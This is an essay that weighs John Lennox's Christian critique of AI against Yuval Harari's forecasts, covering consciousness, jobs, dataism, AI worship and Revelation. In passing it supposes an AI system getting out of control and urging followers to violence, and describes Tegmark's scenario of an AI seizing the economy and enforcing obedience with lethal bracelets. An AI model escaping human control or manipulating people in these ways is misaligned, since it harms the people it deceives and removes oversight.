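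Yet in 2020 he told Reese that anyone who makes artificial general intelligence "will have to produce consciousness". In Mind Matters News' *Exclusive!: John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084* (2020), he called consciousness the "huge barrier" to machines of superior intelligence. Both positions can be right only if driving and surgery do not require consciousness but some other human task does.

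Lennox sometimes avoids the problem by saying that AI only simulates intelligence. If real intelligence includes consciousness by definition, then AGI needs consciousness too. But he defines AGI by what a system can do, and a simulation might do all of that. For example, a system that only simulates a doctor's reasoning could still make a correct diagnosis that saves a patient's life.

Mathematics might be the example Lennox needs of a task that algorithms cannot do as humans do. In the 2023 lecture he expressed sympathy with the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that some human thinking is not algorithmic. Penrose relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, including the statement that the rules themselves are consistent. Penrose thinks that a mathematician can still see that such a statement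 is true, and so cannot be following those rules.

The argument's weak point is its assumption of consistency. The mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the rules do not contradict one another. If the rules are those of her own brain, she cannot know this, and mathematicians do make mistakes. Berlinski quotes Gödel's more careful conclusion that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that nobody can ever solve.

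Lennox gives an example of what machines can do without consciousness. In the February 2026 interview in The Singju Post, he calls protein folding a 50-year-old problem and credits Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, with solving it and working out the structures of over 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleagues used an AI system called AlphaFold to do this.

This makes it hard to maintain that difficult scientific problems require a conscious solver, unless the machine is conscious, which Lennox denies. It does not refute Penrose, who claims only that some human thinking is not algorithmic. It also counts against Lennox's 2020 claim to Mind Matters News that a system's intelligent behaviour is due to its constructor and programmer, since AlphaFold's programmers did not know most of those structures. Lennox's view fits better where a person guides the machine closely, as with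 David Cope, whose software composes in the style of Bach. Lennox writes that this music is made by "Cope plus AI, not by AI alone".

### Moral judgement

Lennox also says that AI "knows nothing about values or right or wrong". In the 2023 lecture he quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, who did not expect current AI, or any he could reasonably foresee, to have a moral sense. Lennox concludes that a machine's ethical code belongs to its makers, and that only a moral being can deserve blame.

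A reader need not be religious to accept that a chatbot can produce the sentence "cruelty is wrong" without caring about anyone. But Harari's forecast does not require machines that care. In the discussion after his Carnegie talk, he described a bank that refuses a loan on an algorithm's advice. The bank cannot explain the refusal, but it trusts the algorithm because the algorithm is usually right. Lennox gives a good reason to worry about banks relying on algorithms in this way, but no reason to think they will stop.

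Lennox makes a much broader claim against atheism, that without God morality becomes a matter of opinion and the powerful decide what is right. Many secular philosophers disagree and think cruelty is wrong whatever anyone believes. Lennox cites Lewis's finding that pagan, humanist and Christian traditions all have some version of the golden rule, and takes this as a sign that God gave everyone a moral compass. Whatever the explanation, this agreement means that people who disagree about God can still agree on many rules for machines.

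### Work and the useless class

Since Lennox grants that unconscious machines can drive and operate, he has to take the useless class seriously. He calls the idea "chilling and dehumanising". In the Solas extract he points out that in Genesis 2 God gives Adam a garden to look after before sin enters the world, so work is part of human purpose. He adds that work is not the whole of life, and that Paul's rule that those who won't work shouldn't eat does not apply to people who cannot find work.

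Lennox asks, "Once AI masters the art of horticulture, will there be a job for Adam?" There might be no paid job, but Adam gardened without pay and could go on doing so even if a machine did it better, just as people still play chess although computers play it better. Losing wages would be a separate problem, and a more urgent one for most people.

Lennox's point about consciousness is most useful for jobs in which people want someone who actually cares. He quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who thinks that relying too much on computer "carers" would betray the user's dignity. Harari told his Carnegie audience that a machine with access to blood pressure and brain activity might read emotions better than a therapist can. Being good at recognising distress would not make the machine feel sympathy. Lennox weakens his case, though, when he discusses Rosalind Picard, who develops computers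 that respond to emotion. He describes her work as simulated care that is still care "as far as the patient is concerned". If patients feel that way, carers could lose their jobs too.

He also compares robots to slaves. He writes that the few who lived off slave labour forgot how to work, and that some people think this is why the Roman Empire eventually collapsed. This explanation is historically weak. Most people in the empire were free and worked, mainly on farms. The eastern half also kept slaves, yet it outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. The worry about lost skills is more reasonable, and Harari observes that many people already have no idea where they are when their phone fails. But Harari's useless class would not own the machines, whereas slave owners were rich and powerful because they owned the slaves.

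Lennox's question about who would pay also depends on ownership. He thinks it "extremely naive" to expect a surplus that could support everyone, because people without work cannot buy what the machines produce. This is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because the state could tax the owners. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then raise output to 120 and cut wages to 20, which leaves the owners with 100. If the state taxed the owners 40 and gave it to the people who had lost wages, the workers would have 60 again and the owners would have 60, up from 40.

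Whether a state would support workers who lose their jobs to automation is a political question, and Harari explains it better than Lennox does. He expects Sweden to tax its companies and look after its people. But if automation ends millions of textile jobs in Bangladesh, he does not believe the American government will tax Google and Amazon to support the workers there. Retraining may not help them much either. Lennox recalls people at an African seminar telling him they lacked the schools to retrain anyone. In the Solas extract, he cites an estimate that 617 million young people lack adequate skills in reading and mathematics.

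### White-collar jobs in 2026

By February 2026 Lennox was more worried about office work. He told his interviewer that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI might take over half of all white-collar jobs within two years. Amodei's May 2025 forecast to Axios was narrower, covering entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Lennox also described a test, without saying who ran it, in which 16 leading lawyers got 60 per cent of a complicated brief right and an AI system got 96 per cent.

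His other example was a software developer who dictated what he wanted from an app, left for some hours and returned to find that the AI had written and tested it. The developer decided that he no longer had a job. Lennox thought this showed agency "in a very restricted but real sense". He warned that a system told to make money from young people's phones might find ways of holding their attention that its designers had never thought of. This was a change from 2020, when he attributed a system's intelligent behaviour to the people who built it.

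Neither the legal test nor the app shows how many jobs will disappear. Lawyers also meet clients and argue in court, so a machine that analyses briefs better than they do takes over only part of their job. The developer still had to decide what the app should do. But a firm whose staff have less to do may need fewer of them, so people could lose their jobs even if no machine can do anyone's whole job.

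## Dataism, AI as a god, and whether Lennox reads Harari fairly

Harari expects people to give machines authority as well as jobs, and the creed he calls dataism would give them a reason to. Lennox discusses this creed alongside the literal worship of AI. In the 2024 edition of *2084*, he quotes Neil McArthur's forecast that sects devoted to AI would appear within a few years or perhaps months, as the Reformed preacher Bredenhof notes in a review. On the next page Lennox quotes Harari's account of Data Religion, whose followers believe that the universe is a flow of data, that organisms are algorithms, and that humanity's task is to build a data-processing system that takes in everything, "and then merge into it".

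Dataism and AI worship are different. A woman who lets an app choose her husband gives it authority, but she does not have to pray to it. Lennox's objection to AI worship can still apply to dataism too, because Christians have usually understood idolatry as putting anything else in God's place, and a dataist does this with information.

### Why Lennox calls it idolatry

In the February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Lennox argued roughly as follows:

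1. People who do not find the true God to worship will find a false one.
2. AI has many of the characteristics people associate with God. It seems to know everything, it is present wherever the internet is, and it watches and listens.
3. People are therefore likely to worship it, and some already do.
4. This is idolatry, and Christians should oppose it.

In *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things*, Muehlenberg quotes a longer list of godlike properties from Lennox's commentary on Revelation. The list also includes immortality, oracle-like answers to almost any question, and the ability to write "scriptures" on request.

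Lennox knows that these properties are partly an illusion. In CBC's *Communicating Truth in an Age of AI and Deception* (2026), a conversation at a London conference of Christian broadcasters, he warned that chatbots "hallucinate" or, as he prefers to put it, tell lies. A system that makes things up is not omniscient, and one that people can't reach without a signal is not omnipresent. This does not weaken his argument, because an idol is supposed to be a false god. In Psalm 115, the psalmist mocks idols that have eyes but cannot see, ears but cannot hear, and noses but cannot smell. Lennox told the broadcasters much the same about AI, sense by sense. The comparison fails for speech, because the psalmist's idols have mouths but cannot speak, whereas a chatbot can answer, which makes it a much more convincing idol than a statue.

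The argument is weaker where Lennox assumes that everyone worships something, since many people do not seem to. He could count devotion to money or a football team as worship, but then "people will worship AI" might mean only that some people will care about it too much. He also calls AI worship a "rapidly growing Silicon Valley religion" without giving figures, and a few small groups would not justify that description.

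Only someone who believes in God can regard idolatry as an offence against him, but Lennox also names two dangers that an atheist should take seriously. The people who control an AI system could manipulate those who worship it, or the system could get out of control and ask its followers to do something violent. He compares this with the power of sect leaders. A chatbot can hold millions of private conversations at once, far more than a sect leader could hold in a day. Lennox expects such systems to seek worshippers "just as Facebook seeks followers". This is consistent with his view that AI has no desires, because the motive can come from a company that wants revenue.

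### Religions made of words

Harari is also worried about AI and religion. On 20 January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would take over anything made of words. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) gives his argument in full. If thinking consists of putting words in order, he said, AI already thinks better than many people. If laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system, and if religion is "built from words", AI will take over religion. He thought this particularly true of Islam, Christianity and Judaism. In Judaism, he said, people have authority because they have learned the words in books, but AI can easily remember all the words in all the Jewish books, which no human can do.

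The title of The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) omits the important "if". Harari went on to ask whether anyone can really reduce spirituality to words in books. He said that thinking also involves pain, fear and love, and that there is "zero evidence" so far that AI feels any of them. He expected an old tension between the letter and the spirit of a religion to become a tension between AIs and humans.

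Harari moves too quickly from expertise to authority. An atheist professor may know the New Testament better than any bishop, but no church obeys him for that reason. Believers would likewise have to decide to treat an AI's answers as binding. Harari's argument about drivers and Google Maps is better because it doesn't depend on such a decision. If a chatbot can answer a question about Jewish law at midnight, in seconds and usually correctly, some people will stop asking the rabbi.

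Lennox discussed Harari's comments soon afterwards in Speak Life's *John Lennox Responds to Shocking Claims About AI*, an interview with Glen Scrivener. He also made a point relevant to Harari's Davos talk in his conversation with the Christian broadcasters, although nobody there mentioned Davos. John's Gospel calls Christ "the Word", and Lennox said this Word became flesh and "did not become an algorithm or an AI system". On this view, the centre of Christianity is a person whom believers can know. A machine could recite every verse about him and still know "nothing of God", as Lennox told his February interviewer.

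If Lennox is right about Christ, Harari's condition is false for Christianity, because the religion is not built only from words. Harari quoted the same verse at Davos to illustrate the tension between word and flesh, so the two men are closer here than Lennox's tone suggests. Both think that something beyond words makes people human, though Harari looks for it in feelings and Lennox in a relationship with God. Harari said in a London conversation in October, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), that religious people must now ask what they are "beyond the words".

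But Christians still do much of their work in words, and AI already does some of it. Lennox once asked ChatGPT for a film scene to illustrate a saying of Jesus in John 11. In about thirty seconds it produced one that he called "absolutely brilliant and usable," and it then offered him camera directions. Bredenhof uses AI to improve his sermons, though not to generate them.

In a worse example, a missionary with a good theological education wrote to Lennox that he had enjoyed one of his talks and wanted to publish it as a booklet in another language. Lennox had never heard of the talk. It came from a website called "Lennox Logic", where a deepfake of him delivered AI-generated lectures, some of them about Middle East politics, to more than seven thousand followers. Google removed the site, and two more appeared almost immediately. The missionary's trust in Lennox was enough for the deepfake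 to mislead him, without any belief that an AI was divine. This is better evidence for Harari's warning about religion than anything Harari offered at Davos.

### Homo Deus, Paul and the beasts of Revelation

Lennox thinks the Bible contains a warning about the programme described in *Homo Deus*. In his second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul writes that before Christ returns a "man of lawlessness" will sit in God's temple and proclaim himself to be God, and that the "mystery of lawlessness" is already at work. Lennox takes this as advice to first-century Christians to watch for a trend in their own culture, where Romans declared dead emperors to be gods and some living emperors wanted the same honour. He thinks Paul would point people today to Harari's book. He traces the ambition to become gods back to Genesis 3, where the serpent promises Eve that she and Adam will be like God.

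Harari gives Lennox some support. He told Noema that he chose the title because "we really are becoming gods in the most literal sense possible". But he was referring to abilities such as creating life, whereas Paul's figure is one man who demands the worship due to God. A laboratory that built a new kind of bacterium would have done something godlike in Harari's sense, even if nobody there demanded worship.

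Revelation 13 describes two beasts. The first rules the world. The second makes people worship a speaking image of the first and lets nobody buy or sell without a mark on the right hand or forehead. Lennox compares this with a scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. As Lennox tells it, an AI gains control of the world's economy, and everyone has to wear a bracelet that records where they go and what they say. The government can use the bracelet to inject a lethal poison into anyone who disobeys. Lennox said first that this was "exactly" what Revelation is about, and then that it was "at least" reasonable to say so.

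The second version is better. Lennox's comparison includes surveillance and control of trade, but his summary of Tegmark does not mention worship, which is central to Revelation 13. Lennox also points to China's social credit system, which he says is "already operating", though only in part. His commentary is more careful, describing what the system could do if the government standardised it and extended it everywhere.

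Christians disagree about these passages. Lennox thinks Revelation concerns the first century, patterns that recur throughout history, and events still to come. Muehlenberg warns that readers who don't share Lennox's interest in future events may object to parts of the commentary. Lennox also says there is "no symbolism" in 2 Thessalonians 2, but a Christian commenting on Muehlenberg's review takes the temple there to be the church and doubts that the Antichrist will be a single man.

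### Taking Harari seriously and Revelation lightly

In the commentary, Lennox finds it "rather odd and inconsistent" that many people take Harari's and Tegmark's scenarios seriously but treat Revelation as fantasy. This would be inconsistent if a scenario's content were the only reason to take it seriously, but there are usually other reasons. Suppose a meteorologist forecasts rain for Saturday, and a neighbour has dreamed that it will rain that day. It is reasonable to pack an umbrella because of the forecast and ignore the dream, even though the two predictions are the same.

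Harari and Tegmark argue from things readers can examine, such as cameras, payment records and facial recognition software. A reader can reject one step of the argument, ask for better evidence or change her mind if the technology disappoints. Lennox accepts Revelation because he believes God inspired it. That may be a good reason if God did inspire it, but a new camera system is not evidence that God did.

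Lennox replies that the critics never ask how Revelation "turns out to be so prescient". The resemblance is not impressive, because it could plausibly have arisen without divine help. John lived under an empire that demanded worship and punished refusal, and rulers in many later centuries have wanted to control trade and loyalty. Lennox himself says that the monster has appeared at different times and in different forms, and that people have been very successful at deciding who the number 666 stands for. If readers in many periods could find a match, it is unsurprising that readers in 2026 can too.

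The forecasts may not be independent of the Bible either. Lennox recalls asking a world-famous technologist whether he thought technology was leading towards a totalitarian world state, and whether he saw something similar in Scripture. The man said yes to both, and Lennox concluded that the technological and biblical predictions were "flowing together". But the man had a biblical background, which Lennox mentioned in his question, so he may have expected technology to lead to a world state partly because he already knew of one from Revelation.

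The comparison does not make Harari's forecast more likely or confirm John's prophecy. Lennox would do better to rest his case for Revelation on the resurrection. If Jesus rose from the dead and promised to return, Christians have a reason to expect his return that does not depend on computers.

Lennox's complaint is fair against people who dismiss Revelation only because it has monsters in it. He points out that "my heart is broken" describes a real sorrow, and that John's monsters stand for real empires or their rulers. A reader who believes none of the predictions can still learn from Revelation 13 about a state that makes trade depend on loyalty. The complaint is also fair against anyone who believes Harari simply because he is famous, since that person has also accepted a prophecy on authority.

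### Forecast, warning or advocacy

Lennox's accounts of Harari vary. In his commentary, he accurately quotes Harari as saying that biological, cyborg and AI engineering are putting humans on a path to "upgrade themselves into gods". Christian Today reports that Lennox mentioned defeating physical death and increasing human happiness. In the February interview, he said that Harari "says what we're going to do now" is take over evolution and turn people into "little gods". He told the broadcasters about "the transhumanist agenda of people like Yuval Noah Harari".

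Every version includes something from *Homo Deus*. But "what we're going to do" could be a prediction or a plan, and by the time Lennox speaks of an agenda, he is treating it as a plan that Harari supports.

The book gives him little support for this. In a critical review, Foresight International quotes Harari's statement that his predictions are an attempt to discuss present dilemmas and "an invitation to change the future". Harari adds that the real future might be completely different. He thinks a prediction can prove wrong because people who hear it may act differently. For example, a forecast of mass unemployment might persuade a government to prevent it.

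Harari also describes dataism from the outside. The sentence Lennox quotes in *2084* begins "Data Religion believes", which is how a historian would summarise any creed. In *The Religion of Data*, Harari tells readers they may not agree that organisms are algorithms but should know that this is "current scientific dogma". At the end of *Homo Deus*, according to Public Discourse, he asks whether life is "really just data processing".

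That does not fully excuse Harari. He relies on the claim that organisms are algorithms when he argues that machines could do any human task, so Lennox can fairly attack the claim even though Harari questions it at the end of the book. The Public Discourse reviewer found that ending confusing. Publishers Weekly's reviewer, like Lennox, thought Harari sounded more certain than his disclaimers suggest. The reviewer noted that Harari claimed to offer "possibilities rather than prophecies" but made a strong case for one particular outcome.

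Still, Harari can sound sure that something will happen without wanting it. His recent statements make his own wishes fairly plain, and Lennox could have made all of them himself. At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to run companies, sue people and perhaps found religions, and how they would prevent this if they did not want it. In October he told a London audience not to "race to superintelligence". He called that race unsafe and "ideological, almost religious", and said that people should use existing AI in medicine and transport instead.

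One of Harari's reasons in October was that nobody knows of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said. There are partial exceptions, such as the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which has no brain but can make a rat less afraid of cats. But the parasite took a very long time to evolve, and people who want to control a superintelligence would have to work much faster.

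Harari could have changed his mind since 2016, so these warnings do not prove what he thought when he wrote *Homo Deus*. But Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who hosted the London event, recalled interviewing him in 2015 and said that he had correctly diagnosed the threat from Silicon Valley even then.

The best defence of Lennox is that Harari's book may encourage the projects it describes, whatever Harari himself wants. Forecasts can help to bring about what they predict. If enough depositors hear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Harari has sold more than 50 million books, according to his host at Davos. When such a popular writer says that humanity's next projects are immortality, happiness and divinity, an investor may conclude that the money is going there anyway, and an engineer with doubts may conclude that someone else will do the work if she refuses.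 Harari can hardly deny that forecasts affect behaviour, since he hopes that his own will, but he cannot choose how people respond to them.

This is a good reason to criticise the way Harari writes, but it does not show that the transhumanist agenda is his. The same criticism applies to Lennox. In the commentary, he worries that headlines calling AI a Frankenstein's monster could "indoctrinate the public" and prepare people to accept the monster of Revelation. If alarming headlines can do that, a long book about the monster and intelligent machines could too.

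Lennox has been more careful with other opponents. He opened a debate with Peter Singer by recommending one of Singer's books, and Singer told him that no Christian had ever treated him like that. He has a reason to simplify Harari, because his contrast between the Gospel and transhumanism works best if someone well known represents transhumanism. He told the broadcasters that many people now know the transhumanist agenda, and that he gets "real traction" by telling them that the Gospel is the exact opposite.

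Muehlenberg and Bredenhof both recommend Lennox's work, and neither asks whether Harari belongs there. Muehlenberg quotes the passages about Harari with approval. Bredenhof quotes the description of Data Religion and adds, "This is also known as transhumanism." This is mistaken, because a transhumanist wants to improve human beings, while a dataist could accept their extinction once something else processed data better.
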